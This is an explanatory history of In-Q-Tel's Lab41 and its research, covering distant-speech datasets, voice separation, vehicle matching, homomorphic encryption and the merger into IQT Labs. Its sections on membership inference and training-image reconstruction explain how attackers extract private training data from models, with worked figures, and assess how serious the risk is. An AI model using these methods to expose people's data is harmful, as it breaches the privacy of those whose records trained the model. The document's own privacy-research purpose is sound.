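VOiCES was recorded in real rooms, but its speech comes from LibriSpeech readers reading books aloud. They had no television or babble in the background, so they did not raise their voices as people do in a noisy room. Their speech also has few of the interruptions and half-finished sentences of ordinary talk. A system could do well on VOiCES and still struggle with real conversation in a noisy place.

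The rotating loudspeaker turned once an hour, and the average recording lasts about 16 seconds, so the voice stays still in almost every recording. The dataset therefore covers people who face different ways, although Richey and colleagues wanted to represent people who move their heads or walk about. *FFASR* found that a moving talker causes a small but consistent increase in errors, which tests on VOiCES would miss.

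The noise was also moderate. Near the closest microphone, the team set the speech to about 65 decibels and the distractors to about 50, so the speech was usually the loudest sound in the room. Anyone can download VOiCES and LibriSpeech, so developers may have trained newer systems on the same passages that testers use. *FFASR* avoids this by using new speech and keeping its test recordings private.

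### Separating two voices

Before VOiCES, Lab41 had worked on the related problem of separating the voices of people who talk at the same time into a single microphone. A program with only one microphone can't use the direction each voice comes from, as it could with several, so it has to rely on the sound alone. *Monaural Audio Speaker Separation Using Source-Contrastive Estimation* (Stephenson, Callier and colleagues, 2017) introduced the lab's method. Stephenson and Karl Ni, who both helped develop it, later worked on VOiCES.

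The program first converts the mixed recording into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. Two people rarely put equal energy into the same cell, so a program can separate the voices by determining which one is louder in each cell. The neural network receives the strengths, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It processes them both forwards and backwards in time and produces an embedding for each cell, which should indicate whose voice is louder there.

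To train the network, the lab mixed recordings of known speakers, so it knew the right answer for each cell. It also gave each training speaker a vector, which the program learned along with the network. For a cell with embedding v and a mixture of two speakers with vectors a and b, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

loss = −½ [log σ(y_a v·a) + log σ(y_b v·b)]

Here y is +1 for the louder speaker and −1 for the other, v·a measures how well the two vectors align, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose speaker A is louder, v·a is 2 and v·b is −2. Both terms are then log σ(2), and the loss is about 0.13. If the values of v·a and v·b are swapped, the loss is about 2.13. Training therefore moves the cell's embedding towards the louder speaker's vector and away from the quieter one's. Lab41 borrowed the idea from Word2Vec, which similarly learns from contrasts between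 words.

The program uses the speaker vectors only during training. For a new recording, it runs the network and sorts the embeddings into clusters with K-means, which groups nearby points around a chosen number of centres. Each cluster should correspond to one voice. The program keeps the cells in one cluster, silences the rest and turns the result back into sound, then repeats this for the next cluster. Since it groups cells by similarity, it can separate people who were not in the training data. But it assigns each cell entirely to one voice, so it loses the quieter person's sound in that cell.

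Source-contrastive estimation also avoids penalising a network for putting the right voices on swapped tracks, which happens when it is trained to produce tracks in a fixed order. Among the alternatives, permutation-invariant training tries every order, and deep clustering compares every cell with every other. A training sample had 40 time steps and 512 frequencies, or 20,480 cells, so deep clustering compares about 210 million pairs. Source-contrastive estimation compares each cell with only the two speakers' vectors, which takes about 41,000 comparisons. A training step took 0.21 seconds, against 0.45 for deep clustering. The saving was smaller than the counts suggest, probably because both methods also spend time running a large network.

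Stephenson and colleagues measured quality as the improvement in signal-to-distortion ratio, which compares the wanted voice with everything else left in the output. These are the gains in decibels for speakers who were not in the training data:

| Mixture | Permutation-invariant training | Deep clustering | Source-contrastive estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two women | 4.23 | 4.01 | 4.39 |
| Two men | 3.88 | 4.94 | 3.98 |
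| A woman and a man | 7.10 | 8.84 | 10.09 |
| All pairs | 5.58 | 6.66 | 7.14 |
| Three speakers | – | 4.33 | 4.37 |

An improvement of 7.14 decibels makes the wanted voice about five times stronger relative to the rest. Most of the Lab41 method's lead over deep clustering comes from pairs of a woman and a man, whose voices are easier to separate because they usually differ in pitch. For two men, Lab41's method was almost a decibel worse, and for three speakers the two methods were about equal. The lab also ran its own versions of the rival methods and gave no margins of error. The evidence for the method's speed is therefore stronger than the evidence for its accuracy.

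The lab made the mixtures by adding clean LibriSpeech recordings together, without echo or background noise, so the results do not show how well the method would work in a real room. Lab41 published the code in a repository called Magnolia, which also covered distant speech and loud or moving sources of noise. Lab41 warned that voice separation no longer ran in the main version of the code, so users had to go back to the first release. The lab supplied one script to fetch that release and the trained models, and another to run the program.

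### Matching vehicles

Lab41 applied embeddings to pictures as well. Lab41's *Pelops* was a project to identify cars by features such as colour, shape and the arrangement of their lights, which could help when a camera cannot read the number plate. One of its methods was a Siamese network, which runs two images through the same neural network and measures the distance d between the resulting embeddings. saurabheights, in *Introduction to Re-Identification*, gives a common form of the contrastive loss used to train such networks:

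loss = y d² + (1 − y) max(0, θ − d²)

For two pictures of the same car, y is 1 and the loss grows with distance, so training pulls the embeddings together. For different cars, y is 0 and training pushes the embeddings apart until d² reaches the margin θ. With a margin of 1 and a distance of 0.5, the loss is 0.25 if the cars are the same and 0.75 if they are different. Training needs many labelled pairs, and one Gab41 post, "850k cars in 24 hours", was subtitled "How to make a dataset fast". Lab41 listed two more posts, one on lessons from matching cars and one on quicker ways to try network designs. The lab archived the Pelops code in December 2017, and its description of the software includes no accuracy figures.

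## Research on machine-learning privacy and the merger into IQT Labs

A trained model can reveal information about its training data, even to people who never see the data. In June 2018 Lab41 started Cyphercat, a collection of software for measuring how much an attacker could learn this way. It covered membership inference, which is an attempt to tell whether a given record was in the training data, and model inversion, which is an attempt to reconstruct the data. It also covered adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model give the wrong answer.

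Cyphercat included baseline versions of the attacks and of common image classifiers, so researchers could compare attacks and defences on the same models. Lab41 reported no results in its notes on the software.

### Membership inference

MIT CSAIL's *Data Privacy and Security* gives the example of a model trained only on patients with HIV. Anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has HIV.

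The attack is possible because models usually do better on records they have trained on. In the simplest version, the attacker gives the model a record and measures the loss, which is how far the prediction is from the right answer. If the loss is below a threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. To choose the threshold, the attacker can train a stand-in, known as a shadow model, on similar data. The attacker knows which records went into the shadow model, and can compare its losses on those records with its losses on others.

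Suppose a test flags 700 of 1,000 training records and 400 of 1,000 other records. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is 0.70 and its false-positive rate (FPR) is 0.40, so its advantage is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. Random guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect test has an advantage of 1.

An advantage of 0.30 can still leave the attacker with mostly wrong guesses, because it ignores how rare training records are among the records being tested. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, use a measure of precision that takes this into account:

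precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the share of tested records that were in the training data. If p is a half, 64 per cent of the flagged records are training records, but if p is one in ten, only 16 per cent are. To reach 95 per cent precision when p is one in ten and still catch 700 training records, the test would have to flag only about four of the 1,000 other records instead of 400.

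### Reconstructing training images

Lab41 staff published results on model inversion. In *Robust or Private?* (2019), Mejia, Gamble and colleagues studied whether defending a model against adversarial examples makes its training data easier to reconstruct. The paper combines two of Cyphercat's subjects, though it does not mention Cyphercat.

They attacked three models that sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a public dataset, into ten classes such as birds and trucks. Two were trained in the ordinary way, and the third had adversarial training, in which a program keeps altering the training images to fool the model and the model learns to classify the altered images correctly.

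The basic attack starts with a plain grey image and repeatedly changes its pixels to raise the model's score for one class. An ordinary model classified the image as a bird within three steps, although it showed mostly meaningless patterns. The attack took 1,136 steps against the adversarially trained model and produced an image that looked like a bird.

Mejia and colleagues attributed the difference to adversarial examples, which surround almost any starting image in an ordinary model. The attack finds one of these long before it finds a realistic image. The ordinary model gave the attack's meaningless bird image a score of 150, while real training images averaged 11. Adversarial training removes many adversarial examples, so the attack has to produce something closer to the training images.

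The team also tried working from coarse to fine detail, a method based on Google's DeepDream. This improved the images from ordinary models but made little difference to images from the adversarially trained model. Another attack used real photographs that the target model had not trained on to train a generator to produce realistic pictures. Against ordinary models, the generator learned to add a little noise that fooled the target, so its pictures reflected the attacker's photographs more than the training data.

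To measure success, the team used the target model's internal features to find the training image most similar to each reconstruction, then measured the distance between the two images' pixels.

| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Validation accuracy (%) | Similarity of features | Pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 99.2 | 82.2 | 0.99 | 132.5 |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 95.7 | 84.9 | 0.78 | 97.1 |
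| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 99.7 | 78.5 | 0.85 | 82.4 |

Of the two models with the same design, the adversarially trained one had a pixel distance about 15 per cent lower. The similarity score is a poor guide because VGG16 had both the highest similarity and the greatest pixel distance. Mejia and colleagues suggested that VGG16 could not distinguish different images of the same class.

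The reconstructions revealed colours and shapes, such as a bird's blue neck and black body. Backgrounds mostly stayed private if they varied within a class, as they did for dogs, but reconstructed boats were surrounded by water. Logos on planes and advertisements on trucks appeared only as blurred lines.

These results suggest that adversarial training weakens privacy, but longer training could explain some of the difference. The adversarially trained model made 200 passes over the data, compared with 100 for the ordinary models, and it fitted its training images more closely than the ordinary model of the same design. Mejia and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not tell whether the attack had recovered particular images or only the general appearance of a class. Recovering general features, such as a bird's blue neck, would not expose anyone's photograph. The basic attack requires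 access to the model's internal calculations, so it is mainly a risk for organisations that share copies of their models.

However, *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (2026) later found that a model's exposure to image reconstruction depends on its adversarial robustness, and that even models that memorise as much of their training data as possible can resist reconstruction. This fits Lab41's explanation that the features that make a model easy to fool also hide its training images.

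### How serious the risk is now

Jebreel and colleagues concluded that membership inference is a weak threat to privacy under realistic conditions. They reviewed the most influential attacks on classifiers and asked whether each worked on models that someone might deploy. They required an attack to reach at least 95 per cent precision when one tested record in ten is a training record, and to use much less computation than training the target model. They also excluded models that overfit, which they defined as doing more than ten percentage points better on training data than on new data. All three of Lab41's image models exceed that limit, with gaps of 10.8 to 21.2 points, so they would have been unusually easy targets.

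They also argued that an attacker rarely learns a new fact about a person for certain. If the training data covers a whole population, the attacker already knows the person is in it. If it covers only part, the record that seems to match may belong to someone else with the same known characteristics.

This argument is weaker when membership in the training data is the secret, as with the HIV model or a model trained on the files of people an agency is watching. Requiring 95 per cent precision is also strict for such cases. It suits a legal standard under which people can plausibly deny being in a dataset, but a hostile intelligence service might act on a much less certain guess.

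The review covers classifiers, and the evidence on language models is more mixed. The review cites studies in which attacks on large models trained on broad data barely beat random guessing. But Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* describes a newer attack that tracks the model's uncertainty from one word fragment to the next to find where guessing turns into confident recall. Brave found memorisation that earlier attacks had missed, though it tested only models with at most 12 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. JetBrains Research (2026) has since proposed another attack that it describes as simple but effective at identifying risks to users' privacy.

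Membership inference probably poses little risk to someone whose data is a tiny part of a huge and varied training set. The risk is likely higher when an organisation repeatedly trains a small model on a narrow set of sensitive records, which is closer to what an agency might do with its own files.

### PySEAL and calculating with encrypted data

Lab41 also worked on protecting data during calculations. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and only the holder of the key can read the answer. Microsoft's SEAL, a popular library for this, is written in C++. *PySEAL* (Titus, Kishore and colleagues, 2018) made it available from Python, which many scientists find easier to use.

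In a toy version of such encryption, the secret key might be 100,003. To encrypt a number below 100, the user adds a random multiple of 100, which serves as noise, and a random multiple of the key. So 3 might become 3 + 100 + 5 × 100,003 = 500,118, and 4 might become 4 + 200 + 8 × 100,003 = 800,228. To decrypt a result, the key holder divides it by the key and keeps the last two digits of the remainder.

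Someone without the key can add the encrypted numbers and get 1,300,346. The remainder is 307, which decrypts to 7, the sum of 3 and 4. Multiplying them gives a remainder of 21,012, which decrypts to 12, but the noise has grown from hundreds to tens of thousands. Multiplying again by the encrypted 3 makes the noise larger than the key, so the result decrypts to 73 instead of 36.

SEAL uses polynomials instead of single numbers and is far more secure, but noise limits it in much the same way. Some encryption libraries can reset the noise during a calculation, a step called bootstrapping. SEAL did not offer this, according to *SoK* (2021), a survey of encryption tools. Programmers therefore had to estimate how many multiplications they needed and choose large enough settings at the start, though larger settings make every operation slower.

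A PySEAL user first chooses these settings, which the software checks, and then creates the keys. The user encrypts the data, runs the calculation and decrypts the result. PySEAL can also combine an encrypted number with an unencrypted one, which saves time when only one side's data is secret. Lab41 packaged everything in a Docker container so that users did not have to compile SEAL themselves.

Titus and colleagues wanted to help biologists in particular. Many genetic studies need more people than one clinic can recruit, but sharing the data is risky because researchers have shown that people can be identified from their genomes. The existing uses that Titus and colleagues listed included private searches for mutations in encrypted genomic data, which Çetin and others had described in 2017.

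One simple way to run a private search is to give each mutation a number. A doctor encrypts the number of the mutation they are looking for and sends it to a database. The database subtracts the encrypted number from each stored number, multiplies the difference by a random number and returns the result, still encrypted. When the doctor decrypts the results, a zero means a match and any other value is random. The people running the database never learn which mutation the doctor searched for or whether it was there.

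An intelligence agency could use the same approach to query another organisation's records without revealing whom it was looking for. Titus and colleagues did not discuss that use but noted that homomorphic encryption could suit many tasks in which several parties share sensitive data. *Encrypted Federated Search Using Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes a Python system for a similar use. It searches encrypted crime reports by turning the search term into a list of zeros and ones and encrypting the list.

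Titus and colleagues gave no timings for PySEAL and acknowledged that slow running times were holding back practical use. Their wrapper made experiments easier to write but did not make the encryption faster. PySEAL filled a gap, since even in 2021 Microsoft's only official wrapper was for .NET languages such as C#. But Lab41 never moved it beyond version 2.3 of SEAL. The developers of *sealed*, a library built on PySEAL, later sought volunteers to help them move to version 3. The crime-report system uses TenSEAL, a newer Python library designed for machine learning.

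One of Lab41's last repositories was GANomede, a project on measuring the abilities and limits of generative models and the "fingerprints" they leave in their output. Lab41 last updated it in April 2020, and the listing shows no programming language, which suggests that the lab published little or no code for it.

### How Lab41 became part of IQT Labs

In-Q-Tel's *our milestones* says that the firm launched Lab41 in 2012 and that the lab "ultimately becomes part of IQT Labs", but gives no date or reason for the merger.

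The name IQT Labs was in use before Lab41's public pages closed. In March 2018 the PySEAL team gave its affiliations as "Lab41, IQT Labs" and "B.Next, IQT Labs" (B.Next was In-Q-Tel's biology lab). IQT Labs was probably then an umbrella name for labs that still worked under their own names. Usage was inconsistent, though, and Mejia and colleagues still wrote "Lab41, In-Q-Tel" in June 2019.

The labs apparently still had separate identities in early 2020. In *Space Start-Ups, Geospatial Analytics using AI and New Space Technology*, a Kratos podcast interview from shortly before March of that year, Ryan Lewis described CosmiQ Works, which he led, as one of In-Q-Tel's applied research labs. CosmiQ Works applied machine learning to satellite images and maps.

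Lab41 last updated the repository that redirects its old web pages to IQT Labs on 13 August 2020, and it archived its blog's repository on 18 August. Its GitHub page now has a notice that Lab41 "has migrated to the broader IQT Labs org". "Org" is also GitHub's word for a shared account, so the notice may refer to a move of code as much as a change in the organisation.

The labs therefore most likely merged in 2020, between the interview and August, although staff may have worked together under the shared name since 2018. In-Q-Tel also rebranded itself in 2020, and replacing several lab names with one would fit that effort. The labs' work had also begun to overlap, as in PySEAL, and that would be a practical reason to combine them.

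It is less clear which of the other labs joined. IQT Labs lists SpaceNet, the satellite-image project that CosmiQ Works co-founded and managed, among its projects. It also lists Bright Poseidon, which identifies biological laboratory instruments on a computer network, as a project "with B.Next", which suggests that B.Next was a partner outside the group. A press release by IQT (2021) also names IQT Labs and B.Next as separate parts of the organisation, so B.Next had either left IQT Labs by then or never fully merged into it. The list includes several cybersecurity projects but credits none to Cyber Reboot, a cybersecurity lab at In-Q-Tel, so it does not show whether that lab joined.

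### Archived code and GitHub stars

When an owner archives a repository on GitHub, it becomes read-only. People can still download and copy the code, but the owner no longer accepts corrections or responds to problem reports there. Owners often archive a repository well after work on it has stopped, so the archiving dates of Lab41's projects are a poor guide to when each one ended. Lab41 last updated Magnolia, its voice-separation software, in October 2018 and PySEAL in July 2019. According to Ecosyste.ms, the last change to Cyphercat's code came in November 2019.

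Lab41's six most popular repositories had these counts in 2024–25:

| Repository | Stars | Forks |
|---|---|---|
| sunny-side-up | 521 | 135 |
| PySEAL | 225 | 86 |
| ipython-spark-docker | 146 | 35 |
| Hermes | 124 | 55 |
| Cyphercat | 98 | 41 |
| Dendrite | 92 | 25 |

A star is a bookmark that any GitHub user can add, whether or not they have run the software. A fork is a user's own copy of the repository, usually made to change the code or keep it. Forks suggest somewhat more serious interest than stars, though many are never changed. PySEAL, Hermes and Cyphercat have roughly two forks for every five stars, compared with about one for every four for sunny-side-up, the sentiment-analysis project.

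Stars are also a poor measure of current use, because people rarely remove them. Cyphercat had 103 by December 2025, according to *Lab41/cyphercat*, although nobody had changed the code for six years. Stars are an even worse measure of use by intelligence agencies, because anyone can download public code without an account, and an agency would have good reason not to let its staff star the tools it uses. The count therefore doesn't show how much agencies use a tool, since they may use it heavily without starring it, and even a large number of stars may come entirely from students.

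### IQT Labs after the merger

IQT Labs kept VOiCES, the collection of distant speech recordings, in its list of projects. It may also have continued some of Lab41's work in biology. One of Lab41's last repositories, krtd, measures the distances between repeats of the same short genetic sequence, a statistic known as the return time distribution. IQT Labs later ran a project called Retidi, which applied "our algorithms" to the origin and host of the virus that causes COVID-19. The name looks like a contraction of "return time distribution", though IQT Labs does not explain it.

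The way of working also stayed close to Lab41's challenge model. IQT Labs says it picks parts of national-security problems that it can tackle quickly and release as open source, with help from experts in government, universities and industry.

The subjects changed more. One theme was small systems that combine sensors, hardware and machine learning, such as SkyScan, which automatically photographs passing planes. Another was AI assurance, or testing AI systems for weaknesses. This testing followed naturally from Lab41's work on privacy, since Cyphercat had tested for one kind of weakness. IQT Labs wanted to examine the whole process, from the sensor that collects the data to the user's experience of the result. Its projects included an audit of a language model and a tabletop exercise in which participants work through an AI failure.

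By June 2025 IQT Labs had 94 repositories on GitHub, compared with Lab41's 69, and SkyScan had 358 stars. In its timeline, which runs to 2024, In-Q-Tel writes that IQT Labs "continues to provide hands-on exploration of emerging technologies". The evidence that the group was still active in 2026 is weaker. In April 2026 its GitHub page still listed active projects and a plan to add work on AI assurance "over the next few months", but the same plan had been there in June 2025.

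In-Q-Tel (2026) says that its approach has also shifted, from one centred on technology or investment to one that starts from its government partners' needs. In Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (2026), Steve Bowsher endorsed the administration's aim to "get tech on-mission faster". A group that builds prototypes could help with that, but open research that takes years to become useful might be harder to justify.
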